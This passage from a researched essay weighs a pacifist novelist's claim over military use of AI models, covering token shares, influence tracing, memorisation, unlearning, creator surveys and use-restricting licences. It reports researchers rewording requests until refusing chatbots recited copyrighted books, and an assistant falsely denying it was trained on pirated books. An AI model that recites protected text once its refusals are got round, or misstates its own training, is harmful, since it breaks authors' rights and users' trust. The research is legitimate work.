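As authors, developers are in a weaker position than the novelist almost everywhere except Japan and China. The short story is clearly a work written by a human, and no statute excludes fiction from moral rights. The novelist's claim fails later, on whether the army used the story and harmed the novelist's honour.

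Developers have a much stronger position as suppliers. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can refuse to do the work, and in the United States it can at least argue that the Constitution protects the refusal. The novelist can't make that argument, because the First Amendment binds the government and a private company trained on the story. The army's use also doesn't make the novelist write anything new.

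However, the compelled-speech argument only protects a developer from having to make a model. Once the army has a copy, it can fine-tune the weights itself, and a developer that publishes its weights gives everyone a copy. The developer then has an uncertain copyright, usually no moral right, and a claim for money against the American government.

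## Measurements of how much one work affects a model

An army that retrains a published model starts from weights that the pacifist novelist's story helped to set. The novelist's claim to a say over the model's use would be easier to defend if the story made a real difference to those weights. Researchers can partly measure whether it did.

### One book among 15 trillion tokens

Developers count text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A 100,000-word novel comes to about 130,000 tokens, and Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion. One copy of the novel is therefore

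130,000 ÷ 15,000,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000000087

of the training data, or roughly nine parts in a billion. The whole collection is as long as 115 million such novels. A 5,000-word short story makes up less than half a part in a billion.

A work's share of the tokens is only a rough guide to its influence, because a popular novel appears many times over and some kinds of text teach a model more than others. In *Kadrey v Meta*, a copyright suit that thirteen authors brought over Llama, the US District Court for the Northern District of California described books as especially valuable training data because they are long, consistent and well written (*Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment*, 2025). But even if a novel's tokens counted a hundred times as much as average ones, the novel would still account for less than one part in a million of the total influence.

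### Meta's figure of 0.06 per cent

During the same lawsuit, *Vanity Fair* reported that an expert witness for Meta had put the effect of a single book on Llama's benchmark scores at less than 0.06 per cent, "a meaningless change no different from noise". In its *Reply in Support of Its Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025), Meta relied on its expert without giving the number, called one book's contribution to performance "infinitesimally small and negligible", and concluded that no market for licensing single books could form.

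The 0.06 per cent figure looks like a limit on what the test could detect, not a measurement of what a book is worth. It is about 70,000 times the novel's share of the tokens. If each book added 0.06 per cent, fewer than 1,700 books would account for the model's entire score. On BoolQ, a benchmark with 15,942 yes/no questions, 0.06 per cent is fewer than ten answers, and two training runs on identical data can easily differ by more than that. The expert's result is consistent with the novel's tiny share of the tokens, but it can't distinguish a tiny effect from none.

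The judge didn't have to decide whether Meta was right about this. He ruled that the authors had no legal claim to the fees they might have earned by licensing their books for training, so it didn't matter whether anyone would have paid. He also noted that everyone in the case agreed that models improve with more high-quality text.

Meta's own experiments measured the effect of many books together. Business Insider's *Inside Meta's secret experiments that improve its AI models* (2025) describes how Meta's researchers replaced part of Llama's training data with books from LibGen, a pirate library, and retrained the model. Fiction alone raised the score on the BoolQ benchmark by 6 per cent. Fiction together with science and technology books raised it by 4.5 per cent, and gains on another benchmark, SIQA, reached 5.5 per cent. The narrower selection oddly did better on BoolQ, which suggests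 that the exact numbers depend a good deal on the test and on chance. Even so, the gains are around a hundred times the figure for one book.

Both results can be true, because a model can learn much the same things from thousands of other novels if any one is removed, while novels as a class are hard to replace. Nick Vincent, a computer scientist who studies the value of training data, argues that the 0.06 per cent figure matters only if every author bargains alone. If all the world's creators acted together, one could credit them with all of the model's performance. He thinks neither extreme is realistic and would measure value by economic sector or firm. He argues that no technical method can pick the right group size, because that depends on how well creators can organise.

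*Plaintiffs' Summary Judgment Reply and Opposition to Meta Summary Judgment* (2025), filed in *Kadrey*, similarly argues that the low value of each book does not prevent a market, because publishers can license many books at once.

### Influence tracing

Benchmark scores measure a model's general ability, but the novelist objects to a particular use. Influence tracing addresses that objection more directly by estimating how much less likely the model would have been to produce a given output if the developer had left a specific work out of the training data.

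The obvious way to find out is to train the model with and without the work and compare. Because training runs differ by chance anyway, researchers would have to do this many times, and nobody can afford it for a large model. The best-known shortcut, the influence function, estimates the answer from the finished weights:

1. Take the output, say a sentence in an army report, and calculate how each weight would have to move to make the model more likely to write it.
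2. Take the training item, say the novelist's story, and calculate which way training on it pushes each weight.
3. Correct for the rest of the training data, which holds some weights firmly in place and leaves others loose.
4. Compare the two sets of movements. If they point the same way, the story made the sentence more likely.

The score is gᵀH⁻¹s, where g and s are the lists of numbers from steps 1 and 2, and H is a table recording how firmly the rest of the data holds each pair of weights in place. If the model learned from N items, removing the story raises the model's error on the sentence by about the score divided by N. Because N is so large, single items nearly always have tiny effects. For a model with 70 billion weights, H would have about 5 sextillion entries, so researchers replace it with much cruder approximations.

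Researchers check a method on a model small enough to retrain. They remove random groups of training items, use the method's scores to predict how the outputs will change, then retrain and measure how well the predictions correlate with the actual changes. A correlation of 1 means the method is perfect, and 0 means it is useless. Andrew Ilyas and Logan Engstrom report in *MAGIC* (2025) that, on large neural networks, existing methods' estimates often correlate only weakly with the true effects. Their method gets close to the true effects by working back through every step of training. However, they tested it only on small models and on fine-tuning, and it must repeat the work for each output being explained, so it is not yet practical for a model trained on 15 trillion tokens.

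At a larger scale, researchers use weaker checks. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025), Chang and colleagues traced the outputs of a model with 8 billion weights to passages in a collection of 160 billion tokens, about 1 per cent as many as Llama 3 was trained on. They tested the passages they found by training the model a little more on them, rather than removing them, and measuring whether its answer became more likely. Their method was better than earlier ones at finding passages that changed the answer, but a keyword search was better at finding passages that stated the relevant fact. An author who sees that an output resembles their book may therefore be wrong to conclude that the book caused it.

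Other researchers trace resemblance anyway, because it doesn't require access to the weights. In *Training Data Attribution for Image Generation using Ontology-Aligned Knowledge Graphs*, Aivalis, Klampanos and colleagues (2025) trained a small image generator on 44,000 captioned fashion photographs. They used a second model to describe every picture in a fixed vocabulary of shapes, materials and patterns, which more than doubled the number of features per picture, from 3.4 to 7.9. They then ranked the training pictures by how many features each shared with a generated one, and tested the influence of the closest matches by removing them and retraining. But many striped cotton shirts share the same eight features, and the retraining check isn't available for commercial generators. Aivalis and colleagues describe both retraining and influence functions as impractical for closed models.

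*A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (June 2026) calls the whole problem "still largely unsolved", partly because commercial developers don't disclose their training data.

Better tools might not help the novelist much. If someone could trace a list of targets to its sources, the most influential ones would probably be military manuals, maps and news reports, whose authors may not object to this use. A rule that gave people a say in proportion to their influence on an output would then favour contributors who write about war over a pacifist who writes short stories.

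### What models memorise

Memorisation gives a few authors much stronger evidence. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) tests a book by sliding a 100-token window through it. The study gives the model the first 50 tokens of each passage and calculates the probability that the model will produce the next 50 word for word. On the stricter of its measures, a passage counts as memorised if that probability is above one half.

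Llama 3.1 70B passed this test on 42 per cent of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, compared with 4.4 per cent for the similarly sized Llama 1 65B. The researchers wrote that, for some books, memorisation in the Llama 3 generation was ten times their worst-case expectation. They also recovered long stretches of out-of-copyright works by Carroll, Fitzgerald and Joyce, and of books by Tolkien, Camus, Dan Brown and Sheryl Sandberg. They later rebuilt a highly memorised book from a single opening prompt by feeding the model's own output back to it. But Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only 0.13 per cent of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, the first-named plaintiff in the suit against Meta.

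In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed and colleagues tried the same with commercial systems. They asked each system to continue a book from its opening words and then to keep going, and measured how much of the original it reproduced in long, nearly verbatim blocks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first, so the researchers reworded the request until the models complied.

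| Model | Book | Share recovered | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 4.4% | Passages the model completes more often than not |
| Llama 3.1 70B | The same | 42% | The same |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.13% | The same |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 95.8% | Long near-verbatim blocks |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | The same | 76.8% | The same |
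| Grok 3 | The same | 70.3% | The same |
| GPT-4.1 | The same | 4.0% | The same |

The two measures aren't comparable, and the figure for GPT-4.1 is low partly because the model eventually refused to continue. A refusal shows that the developer has trained the model not to recite, but the text may still be in the weights.

In *Kadrey*, Meta told the court that none of the original expression from any individual work remains in Llama. The study of open-weight models refutes that general claim, but the judge had evidence only about the plaintiffs' books. Meta's expert could get no more than 50 tokens from them, even with prompts designed to make models recite. The plaintiffs' expert reached 50 tokens in 60 per cent of tests on the Llama model most prone to reciting, and conceded that it could not reproduce any significant percentage of the books. Meta had also trained its models not to repeat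 copyrighted text, which might have hidden some memorisation, but the result for *Sandman Slim* suggests there was little memorisation to hide.

Models memorise some texts more than others mainly because some are repeated more often in the training data. Llama 3.1 70B has about one weight for every 214 tokens it was trained on, so it can't store everything. A sentence that appears once shifts the weights slightly towards predicting its next word, and millions of other sentences then shift them elsewhere. A sentence that appears thousands of times shifts the same weights the same way every time. Meta's expert made a similar point in his report, which the plaintiffs quote, writing that models tend to memorise "texts that appear very frequently". A famous novel appears in many pirated copies, and reviews, fan sites and school essays quote it repeatedly. A handful of copies evidently isn't enough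 for a model to memorise a book, since Meta had downloaded at least 666 copies of the *Kadrey* plaintiffs' books.

So the writers who can best show that a model contains their work are mostly famous, and many are wealthy or no longer alive. A model may well have picked up the plot or a turn of phrase from the novelist's short story without keeping any passage that an expert could extract.

### Taking a work out again

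The only sure way to remove a work from a model is to train a new model without it. Meta reported that training Llama 3.1 70B took about 7 million hours of specialised processor time. At a rental price of $2 an hour, retraining it to remove one short story would cost about $14 million. Reviews and quotations of the story elsewhere on the web would still be in the data. The *Kadrey* plaintiffs didn't ask for a preliminary order making Meta retrain without their books.

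*Unlearning* methods are meant to get the same result with less computation. The simplest kind runs training in reverse on the unwanted text, so each step makes the model worse at predicting that text, while ordinary training on other text preserves the model's general ability. Other methods train the model to give bland or made-up answers when someone asks about the work.

In tests, much of the material erased from a model came back when the model was compressed. Zhang and colleagues, in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025), studied unlearning methods that try to preserve a model's usefulness. The treated models kept on average 21 per cent of what they were supposed to forget. When the researchers stored the weights with fewer digits, a routine step that lets a model run on cheaper hardware, the figure rose to 83 per cent. The unlearning had changed the weights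 so slightly that rounding undid most of it. An army that compressed a model for use in the field could therefore unintentionally restore a book the model had been made to forget.

Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger, in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), found that a little extra training on some of the facts that models had been made to forget brought back others that the training didn't include. The models recovered 88 per cent of their original accuracy, so most of the information had never been removed.

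Unlearning has a different problem when the model never memorised the work. If tracing can't detect the work's effect beforehand, it can't confirm afterwards that unlearning removed that effect.

Developers can make removal easier by designing for it from the start. In 2025 the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, released FlexOlmo, a language model in which each data owner trains a separate module on its own material. Whoever runs the model can leave a module out without retraining the rest. In principle, a group of novelists could let hospitals use their module and withhold it from armies. But this protects only data that goes into a module, and once an army has its own copy of the model, somebody has to enforce the restriction.

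### Consequences for the five forms of claim

How much these findings matter depends on why the novelist claims a say. If it is because the novelist helped to build the model, a contribution of half a part in a billion supports only a weak claim, although Parfit gives reasons not to treat small contributions as nothing. If it is because the developer needed permission to copy the story, the size of the effect is irrelevant, since the developer needed permission even if the story turned out to be useless.

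These measurements support a veto least. The army's model would work just as well without the novelist's story, so the novelist would be stopping a use that doesn't measurably depend on it. J. K. Rowling could at least show that some models contain her text, the kind of fact that persuaded the judges in Munich. But a system that selects targets doesn't reproduce *Harry Potter*, so even she would have trouble showing that this use relies on it.

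The measurements support **removal from future training** much more strongly. If one book is as negligible as Meta maintained, a license for it is worth almost nothing, but Meta also loses almost nothing by leaving it out when the author asks. The experiments with LibGen indicate that the developer loses something only when authors withdraw in large numbers, which would give it a reason to negotiate.

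Nobody can yet calculate a reliable price for one book from its effect on a model. *A Human-Centric Framework* points out that blanket licences can pay groups of creators without tracing individual contributions, but a creator who wants recognition needs the tracing. Bill Gross, whose company ProRata sells a compensation system, wants developers to pay creators once for training and again whenever an answer relies on their content. The second payment would need the kind of tracing that works worst at scale.

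A public disclaimer that says only that the author never agreed to the use requires no measurement. A statement that the author's work played no part would be false if the work was in the training data, however little it affected the model.

The **right to be told** that a developer trained on a work is the easiest to satisfy technically. A developer that keeps its training data can search it, and the Allen Institute offers a tool, OLMoTrace, that matches its models' outputs against trillions of tokens of training text within seconds. But developers have reasons not to disclose this. The *Kadrey* plaintiffs' brief quotes an internal Meta document: "in no case would we disclose publicly that we had trained on libgen". The brief also describes a script that stripped copyright notices from the opening and closing quarters of each book. An author could not find out by asking the chatbot either.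 According to the brief, Meta's assistant answered "no" when asked whether it had trained on LibGen, and a Meta witness recognised that the answer was false.

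## Surveys and experiments on what creators want and what harms them

Most writers, artists and programmers surveyed about AI want developers to ask before training on their work, and to pay for it. This gives the pacifist novelist only limited support, because an author can want both things and not mind whether the model is used in a hospital or an army. The published survey results are far more about permission and payment than about what the model is used for.

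### Twenty interviews

For *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work*, Kyi, Mahuli and colleagues (2025) held hour-long video interviews with seven artists and designers, six writers and seven software developers. They recruited through their own contacts and Fiverr, a freelance marketplace, and paid each person €30. Most participants were in their twenties. The sample is too small to show how common a view is, but the interviews were long enough for people to explain their reasons.

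Almost all of them wanted developers to ask first, and all of them wanted payment, though many employees thought their salary covered it until they left the company. Several minded training on their personal projects much more than on their paid work. A product designer in France didn't really care about training on what he made for his employer, but said he would be angry if anyone profited from things he had made for himself. He presumably worked hard on both, so his reaction fits the personality theory of moral rights better than the argument from labour.

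Some of them wanted credit, but others thought they weren't famous enough for it to matter, or that it belonged to their employer. A few didn't want their name associated with a model because they couldn't control what people did with it. The French designer said "I would be pissed if someone used my work for political reasons", and gave the example of a far-right group making images with a model trained on his designs. An industrial designer compared this to the inventor of the Keurig coffee machine, who came to regret the waste it caused.

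Of the interview responses, these last two come closest to the novelist's complaint. The attribution right could make things worse for people who feel this way, because they want less connection with the output. The designer's example also involves pictures that people would see, so it is more like the recruiting poster than the codebook.

The interviews raise two further problems for any scheme based on consent. A software engineer in Canada was fairly comfortable with training because the tools were still weak, but said he would be much more reluctant if they became good enough to threaten his job. If an AI developer asks him only once and can't later remove his code from the weights, it may end up relying on consent he no longer gives. Employees also doubted that they could refuse. One engineer said his company owned the code and could do as it liked with it.

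### What writers tell their own organisations

Much larger surveys have found similar views on permission and payment. In 2024 the Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society (ALCS), which collects fees for British writers, surveyed 13,574 of its members. According to Publishers Weekly's *U.K. Authors Weigh In on AI Licensing in New Survey*, respondents weren't necessarily against training on their work, provided that developers asked permission (91%), paid fairly (96%) and gave credit (87%). About 81% would welcome a collective licence.

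ALCS had an interest in that last figure. The Bookseller's *ALCS launches AI report in parliament of 13,500 authors showing major concerns* explains that the survey was partly about two licensing options through which ALCS would pay writers. Self-Publishing Advice adds that people who already receive fees from ALCS are likely to be open to licensing. Also, agreeing that payment should be a condition doesn't mean agreeing that payment would be enough.

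Australian writers and illustrators were less accommodating. The vast majority said they would refuse consent even if paid, and of those who would agree for money, around half wanted at least $1,000 per work. Some of the difference may come from how the organisers worded the question, but the results suggest that payment would satisfy some creators, while many others would still refuse.

In the United States, the Authors Guild heard from more than 2,400 authors and reported that they overwhelmingly wanted consent and compensation. *FicSim* (2025), which describes a fan fiction dataset, cites a Guild figure that 96% opposed training without explicit consent. Musicians seem mainly worried about their income. In a 2024 study for GEMA and its French counterpart SACEM, with more than 15,000 responses, 71% feared that AI would stop them making a living from their music.

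People who feel strongly about AI are more likely to answer these surveys, and some surveys get few responses. Theatre Full Stop's *SoA survey reveals a third of translators and quarter of illustrators losing work* reproduces a press release from the Society of Authors, a British writers' union. The union surveyed its 12,500 members and other authors and received nearly 800 responses. Even if every response came from a member, the views of the other 94% of members are unknown. Copyright Licensing New Zealand's *Writers & Publishers AI survey results* (2025) is based on 120 responses to a link sent by email and social media.

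The survey organisers aren't neutral either. The Australian Society of Authors introduces its survey as a study of how "the theft of their work" has affected authors and illustrators. Members who had followed its campaign would have known which answers supported it.

These biases probably exaggerate how strongly creators feel, but I doubt they explain the whole result, since majorities above 90% appear in different countries and the ALCS sample was large. Creators also have a practical reason to want more than a promise. *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (2026), by researchers at Sony AI, notes that many content owners don't trust developers to respect their choice about training.

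Surveys are less reliable on facts that respondents can't easily check. In the ALCS survey, 77% of writers didn't know whether a developer had trained on their work. A year later, a Cambridge researcher surveyed 258 published novelists, and 59% said they knew developers had trained on theirs (University of Cambridge, *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work entirely*). Both figures may be accurate, because in March 2025 *The Atlantic* published a searchable list of the books in LibGen, the pirate library that Meta had used. But finding a novel on that list doesn't establish which companies trained on it.

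In the Cambridge survey, 39% of novelists also said that AI had already reduced their income. If they are right, that is a harm, but it comes from competition, as it does for illustrators who lose commissions.

### Whether the purpose matters to creators

None of these results separates military uses from medical or commercial ones. An author who tells ALCS that developers should ask her permission might grant it for every use. The surveys therefore give good support to a right to refuse training, but almost no evidence that many creators would veto military uses.

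*Tracing Generative AI in Digital Art* (2025), a study of Chinese painters, also leaves out what a model is used for, though it lists 18 questions about attitudes to AI. These include whether training without authorisation is unethical, whether artists should decide if their work goes into training, and whether AI-assisted pictures should cost less.

MIT Press, an academic publisher, gave its authors more room to comment on how the AI would be used when it asked whether, and on what conditions, they would support licensing their work for training. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Who Controls Knowledge in the Age of AI* (2025) reports that most wanted consent, attribution and compensation. One author objected to turning writing into "an abstracted mess of training data". That complaint is about what training does to a book, so it would apply even if the customer were a hospital.

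This is a serious gap in the case for a claim over use, and an inexpensive experiment could fill it. A researcher could ask creators to license the same work for a model, randomly tell each one that the customer is a hospital, an advertiser, a police force or an army, and compare how many refuse and what the others charge.

### Engineers and researchers

People who build software have answered more directly relevant questions. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 524 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Respondents were overwhelmingly against researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons but much less opposed to other military applications, particularly logistics.

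If contributors feel the same way, a veto on "military use" would be too broad, since it would also stop a model from planning food deliveries to a base. But Zhang and colleagues wanted to know what researchers should agree to work on, and a researcher can refuse to build a weapon without claiming a right over a model that other people built from her published work.

Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023), in *It's about Power*, surveyed 115 people and interviewed 21, asking engineers to describe their own ethical concerns. These included military work, surveillance, privacy and advertising. Because the engineers raised these subjects themselves, their answers are better evidence that they care about the purpose of their work than choices from a list would be. However, people who volunteer for a study of ethical concerns are presumably more likely to have them. Even relatively powerful engineers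 often couldn't get their concerns resolved.

Open-source contributors may expect less control than other creators. In *Limits and Possibilities for "Ethical AI" in Open Source*, Widder, Nafus and colleagues (2022) studied contributors to an open-source program for making deepfakes. They found that the norms of open-source licensing, which let anyone use the code for any purpose, limited how far contributors felt able to prevent harmful uses. People who can't accept that condition may never contribute, so those who do could be more relaxed about how their code is used than programmers in general.

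### What a credit is worth

Survey respondents can say that credit matters without giving anything up for it. In *What's a Name Worth?*, Sprigman, Buccafusco and Burns (2013) tried to measure how much money creators would give up for credit. Each participant entered a photograph in a contest with a $1,000 prize, supposedly against 99 others, and named the lowest price at which they would sell their chance of winning. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three offers. In the first, sellers gave up only the prize. In the other two, a sold photograph that won would also appear on a major website, either without the photographer's name or with it. Someone who values credit should accept less money when the offer includes it.

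| Offer to the photographer | Average asking price, online sample (180 people) | Average asking price, professionals and serious amateurs (77 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Money only | $177 | $440 |
| Money and publication without a name | $227 | $339 |
| Money and publication with a name | $132 | $235 |

In the online sample, photographers who would get a credit asked for $132 on average, against $202 in the other two groups. If credit made no difference, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in twenty. Among the professionals and serious amateurs, publication with a name cut the price by nearly half compared with money alone. But that comparison mixes the value of a name with that of publication, and the difference between publication with and without a name wasn't statistically reliable in such a small sample.

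The amounts deserve little weight because participants, on average, thought they had a 40 to 50% chance of getting the $1,000. The actual chance was one in a hundred, which is worth $10.

Sprigman and colleagues then ran another experiment, in which about 420 people priced a photograph for a designer to use. Half started with a deal that included credit, and wanted $14.77 more to give it up. The other half started with a deal that had no credit, and would accept only $3.61 less to get it. People valued the same credit about four times as highly when they already had it. Granting moral rights may therefore create some of creators' attachment to them, which makes it risky to use that attachment as an argument for granting them. Sprigman and colleagues also warn that a default right could make deals harder to reach.

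A later experiment suggests that creators will trade credit for money. Kantorowicz, Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and Nahmias (2025), in *The price of creativity*, had 1,264 people in Britain and the United States choose repeatedly between two imaginary contracts for a landscape photograph they had taken, with no money changing hands. Credit affected their choices more than any single economic right did. But members of the British public were indifferent between £25 with a credit and £50 without one, so they valued the credit at about £25.

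### Selling the right to alter a photograph

The integrity right is closer to the novelist's concerns than credit is. Bechtold and Engel (2017) tested it with real payments in *The Valuation of Moral Rights*. They advertised a photo competition online, and 202 photographers from 24 countries completed it without knowing it was an experiment. Each received $10 for an exclusive licence. Bechtold and Engel then offered to buy further permissions one by one, for up to $100 each. They bought from the photographer who asked for the least and paid the second-lowest asking price, so nobody could gain by misstating their price.

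Only 23.5% of the photographers would sell permission to alter their photograph at any price up to the limit, and 30.3% would sell permission to omit their name. Those willing to sell asked for about $39 and $35 on average, respectively, several times what they had received for the licence. American and European photographers differed little, which is some evidence that the law does not create this reluctance to sell.

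Only 38% of the photographers would let the buyer pass the ordinary licence on to somebody else, which involves no moral right, so much of the reluctance may have been a general dislike of signing away more. The photographers don't seem to have refused because they cared who ended up with the picture, a motive that would have helped the novelist's case. More of them (33%) would sell permission to alter it when the buyer could pass that permission on to a stranger than when the buyer could not, and people who worried about the eventual user should have been less willing. Most of the photographers were amateurs or beginners, and only 14 called themselves professionals.

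Other people also seem to care about alterations. Bechtold and Engel describe two earlier studies by Spellman and Schauer (2009), which found that people object more to changes in an artwork than in an ordinary product, and more still if the artwork expresses a social opinion. This means people would object especially strongly to cutting the ending of the anti-war novel. But the respondents' own politics affected their judgement, so people with different views on war might disagree about how bad the cut was.

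### Whether an offensive association reduces demand

Hansmann and Santilli's economic defence of the integrity right assumes that mistreating one work can lower the value of others. American trademark law on "tarnishment" (harm to a brand from an unsavoury association) rests on a similar assumption. Buccafusco, Heald and Bu tested that assumption in *Testing Tarnishment in Trademark and Copyright Law* (2017), using posters for pornographic versions of well-known films.

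Researchers recruited 1,260 people online and told them that cinemas wanted advice on which films to show. Participants saw 30 pairs of film posters and chose the film in each pair that they thought would make more money. Beforehand, one group had seen posters for pornographic versions of some of the films, such as *Titanic*, a control group had seen the ordinary posters for those films, and a baseline group had seen no posters for them.

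People chose the target films 57.6% of the time after seeing the pornographic versions, compared with 55.2% in the baseline group and 53.3% in the control group, so the offensive association apparently helped slightly.

In a second experiment, 931 people whose politics were closer to those of the American public chose which films they would rather see. With the pornographic posters, they chose the target films about as often as at baseline (48.7% against 48.8%). The control group chose them less often (42.4%), perhaps because some people avoided picking the same film twice. The evidence that pornography raised demand therefore depends partly on the comparison group, and it is safer to conclude that demand didn't fall much.

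Participants also chose between possible sequels, picking the targeted ones 44.7% of the time after seeing the pornographic posters and 47.2% of the time otherwise, a gap that chance could explain. Only the most socially conservative participants showed a larger drop, from 53% in the baseline group to 41%, and it wasn't reliable when compared with the control group. Buccafusco and colleagues calculated that their smallest samples were big enough to detect a difference of five percentage points, so they could have missed a loss of two or three points.

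The participants looked at each pornographic poster for five to thirty seconds and answered soon afterwards. A small pilot gives weak evidence that the effect could be different when people display their tastes in public. Its 303 participants chose which of two films they would like a T-shirt from, and the share choosing *Les Misérables* over *The Avengers* fell from 35% to 20% after they saw the pornographic version. Overall, however, participants were not significantly less likely to choose the targeted films, and Buccafusco and colleagues give the result little weight.

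These results weaken the argument that authors need an integrity right to protect their sales, at least where the offence is sexual and the audience is mostly young and liberal. They don't show how a recruiting poster would affect a pacifist novelist's readership, since those readers may have chosen the novelist partly for the pacifism.

Sales figures also don't measure most of what the integrity right protects. A pornographic version could humiliate a director and still bring more people to the original film. Buccafusco and colleagues measured what participants thought of the films, not of the people who made them. The court in Helene Fischer's case was concerned that voters might think she was going along with the party. A researcher could test that worry by showing everyone the same rally video, with a singer's song in only half the copies, and asking which party they think the singer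 supports.

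## Licences that forbid particular uses

Authors who have no moral right over a use can still bargain about it. If the army needs permission to print a paragraph of the novel, the novelist can sell that permission for a museum display and refuse it for a recruiting poster. Some AI developers set similar limits on the use of their models, and a few forbid all military use. The control these limits give depends on the law used to enforce them.

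### Conditions and promises

In American law, a term in a copyright licence can be either a condition or a promise. If "no recruiting posters" is a condition, the licence doesn't cover recruiting posters, so an army that prints the work on one infringes copyright. If it is a promise, the army still has permission to copy the work and has only broken a contract.

A pacifist novelist who wants to forbid military uses needs the ban to be a condition of the copyright licence, rather than only a contractual promise. Copyright owners can sue anyone who copies without permission, including people they never dealt with, and can often get a court order to stop the copying. A contract binds only those who agreed to it, and the usual remedy is compensation for lost money, but the novelist may not have lost any.

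The leading rulings concern software. Robert Jacobsen, a physicist who wrote free software for controlling model trains, sued a company that had copied his files without the credits his licence required. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a federal appeals court held that including the credits was a condition of copying, largely because the licence gave permission "provided that" users included them. The company could therefore be liable for copyright infringement.

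Two years later, another appeals court limited when breaking a use restriction counts as copyright infringement. Blizzard, the maker of *World of Warcraft*, forbade players to use programs that played the game for them. In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), the judges held that breaking such a rule infringes copyright only if the forbidden conduct involves something copyright controls, such as copying or adapting. Otherwise, they reasoned, a software company could turn any behaviour it disliked into infringement by forbidding it in the licence.

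Under that rule, the novelist could enforce a condition against the recruiting poster, because printing is copying, but not against the codebook, because looking up a word on page 90 copies nothing. An army that runs a language model makes a copy when it installs the weights, but it's less clear that asking the model for a list of targets involves any further act that copyright controls.

### Software for any purpose

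Programmers have argued about use restrictions for decades, and most of the institutions they built reject them. The free software movement, which Richard Stallman founded in the 1980s, holds that users should have four freedoms, including the freedom to run a program for any purpose. The Open Source Definition, which the Open Source Initiative (OSI) has maintained since 1998, rules out any licence that restricts use in a particular "field of endeavor". A licence that forbids military use therefore qualifies as neither free software nor open source.

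Stallman defended the rule in *Why Programs Must Not Limit the Freedom to Run Them* (2012). He doubted that a licence would stop people who do terrible things, and he noted that a computer system combines many programs. If each author added a different ban, users would have to obey all of them. This is again the problem of conflicting vetoes, which software developers solved by agreeing that no author would have a veto.

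Such licences can also be vague. Douglas Crockford released some widely used code under a licence with the line "The Software shall be used for Good, not Evil." He later told audiences that IBM had asked for an exemption because it couldn't answer for what its customers might do, and that he had granted it.

The programmer Coraline Ada Ehmke wrote the Hippocratic License in 2019, after a dispute over a software company's contract with the US immigration enforcement agency. It prohibits uses that violate human rights, and later versions rely on documents such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which give a court a more detailed standard than the word "evil". Version 3 lets a programmer add optional clauses, including one on military activities, so a pacifist could specifically prohibit military use. The OSI does not regard it as an open-source licence. Few projects have adopted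 it, and no court seems to have ruled on it.

### Responsible AI licences

AI researchers took up the idea in *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2020), which proposes writing enforceable limits on use into the licences for AI systems. It mentions people who create data among those who might write the limits, but in practice model developers have written nearly all of them.

Responsible AI Licenses (RAILs) have two main parts: a list of forbidden uses, and a duty on anyone who passes on the model, or a modified version of it, to impose the same list on the next user. That duty is meant to overcome the main weakness of a contract, which is that it binds only the people who signed it.

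Many of these licences do not restrict military use. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (McDuff, Korjakow et al., 2024) compared 77 clauses from seven licences. Almost all the licences covered discrimination, disinformation and breaking the law, but only some covered military uses such as weapons or surveillance. The licence for BLOOM, a large multilingual language model, forbids predicting whether a person will commit a crime but has no clause on war.

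McDuff and colleagues also counted the licences on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, and found that the share with RAILs rose from 1% to 24% in about sixteen months. Later counts in *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) and in an update by McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025), *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence*, give lower shares.

| Date | Models under such licences | Share of licensed models | Counted by |
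|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | 209 | 1% | McDuff and colleagues |
| January 2023 | 4,035 | 10% | McDuff and colleagues |
| January 2024 | 41,700 | 24.0% | McDuff and colleagues |
| April 2025 | 114,797 | 19.0% | Jewitt and colleagues |
| May 2025 | About 78,000 | 12.1% | McDuff and colleagues |

The last count of models is calculated as 12.1% of the nearly 650,000 models with licences. The two 2025 figures are only weeks apart, so the gap between them must come mostly from different definitions of a licence that forbids particular uses. By either figure, the number of models with these licences kept growing while their share fell. The counts are also a limited guide to developers' convictions, because many of these models are modified versions of a few popular ones, such as Stable Diffusion, and inherited their terms.

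Better evidence of what people want to forbid comes from an online tool that McDuff and colleagues ran for 14 months. Users built 308 licences by adding optional clauses to a fixed list. They often chose clauses on disinformation and seldom chose those on warfare or on injury and death. McDuff and colleagues think this is because people find it hard to imagine a text generator hurting anyone. That may be right, but some users may not have minded military use.

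### "Any military purpose"

MiniMax, a Chinese developer, released the weights of its M3 model in 2026 under a licence with an appendix of prohibited uses. Users agree not to "Assist with, engage in or otherwise support any military purpose."

MiniMax's ban on military purposes is very broad, covering logistics as well as weapons, but it may be enforceable only as a contract term. MiniMax grants its permission "subject to the following conditions", and the numbered conditions that follow concern copyright notices and commercial use. The ban comes later, after the words "You agree you will not use". An American judge could easily read that as a promise rather than a condition. MiniMax might then have a contract claim against a user who accepted the licence, but no infringement claim against an army that got the weights from somebody else.

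Meta's licences for its Llama models had a similar ban. In November 2024, Clegg (2024) announced in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* that Meta was making Llama available to US defence and national security agencies and to contractors including Lockheed Martin, Anduril and Palantir. Scale AI was already adapting it to help plan operations and identify adversaries' vulnerabilities. Yet the terms for Llama 4, released the following year, still prohibit use for "Military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage", as reproduced by ScanCode LicenseDB, a catalogue of software licences.

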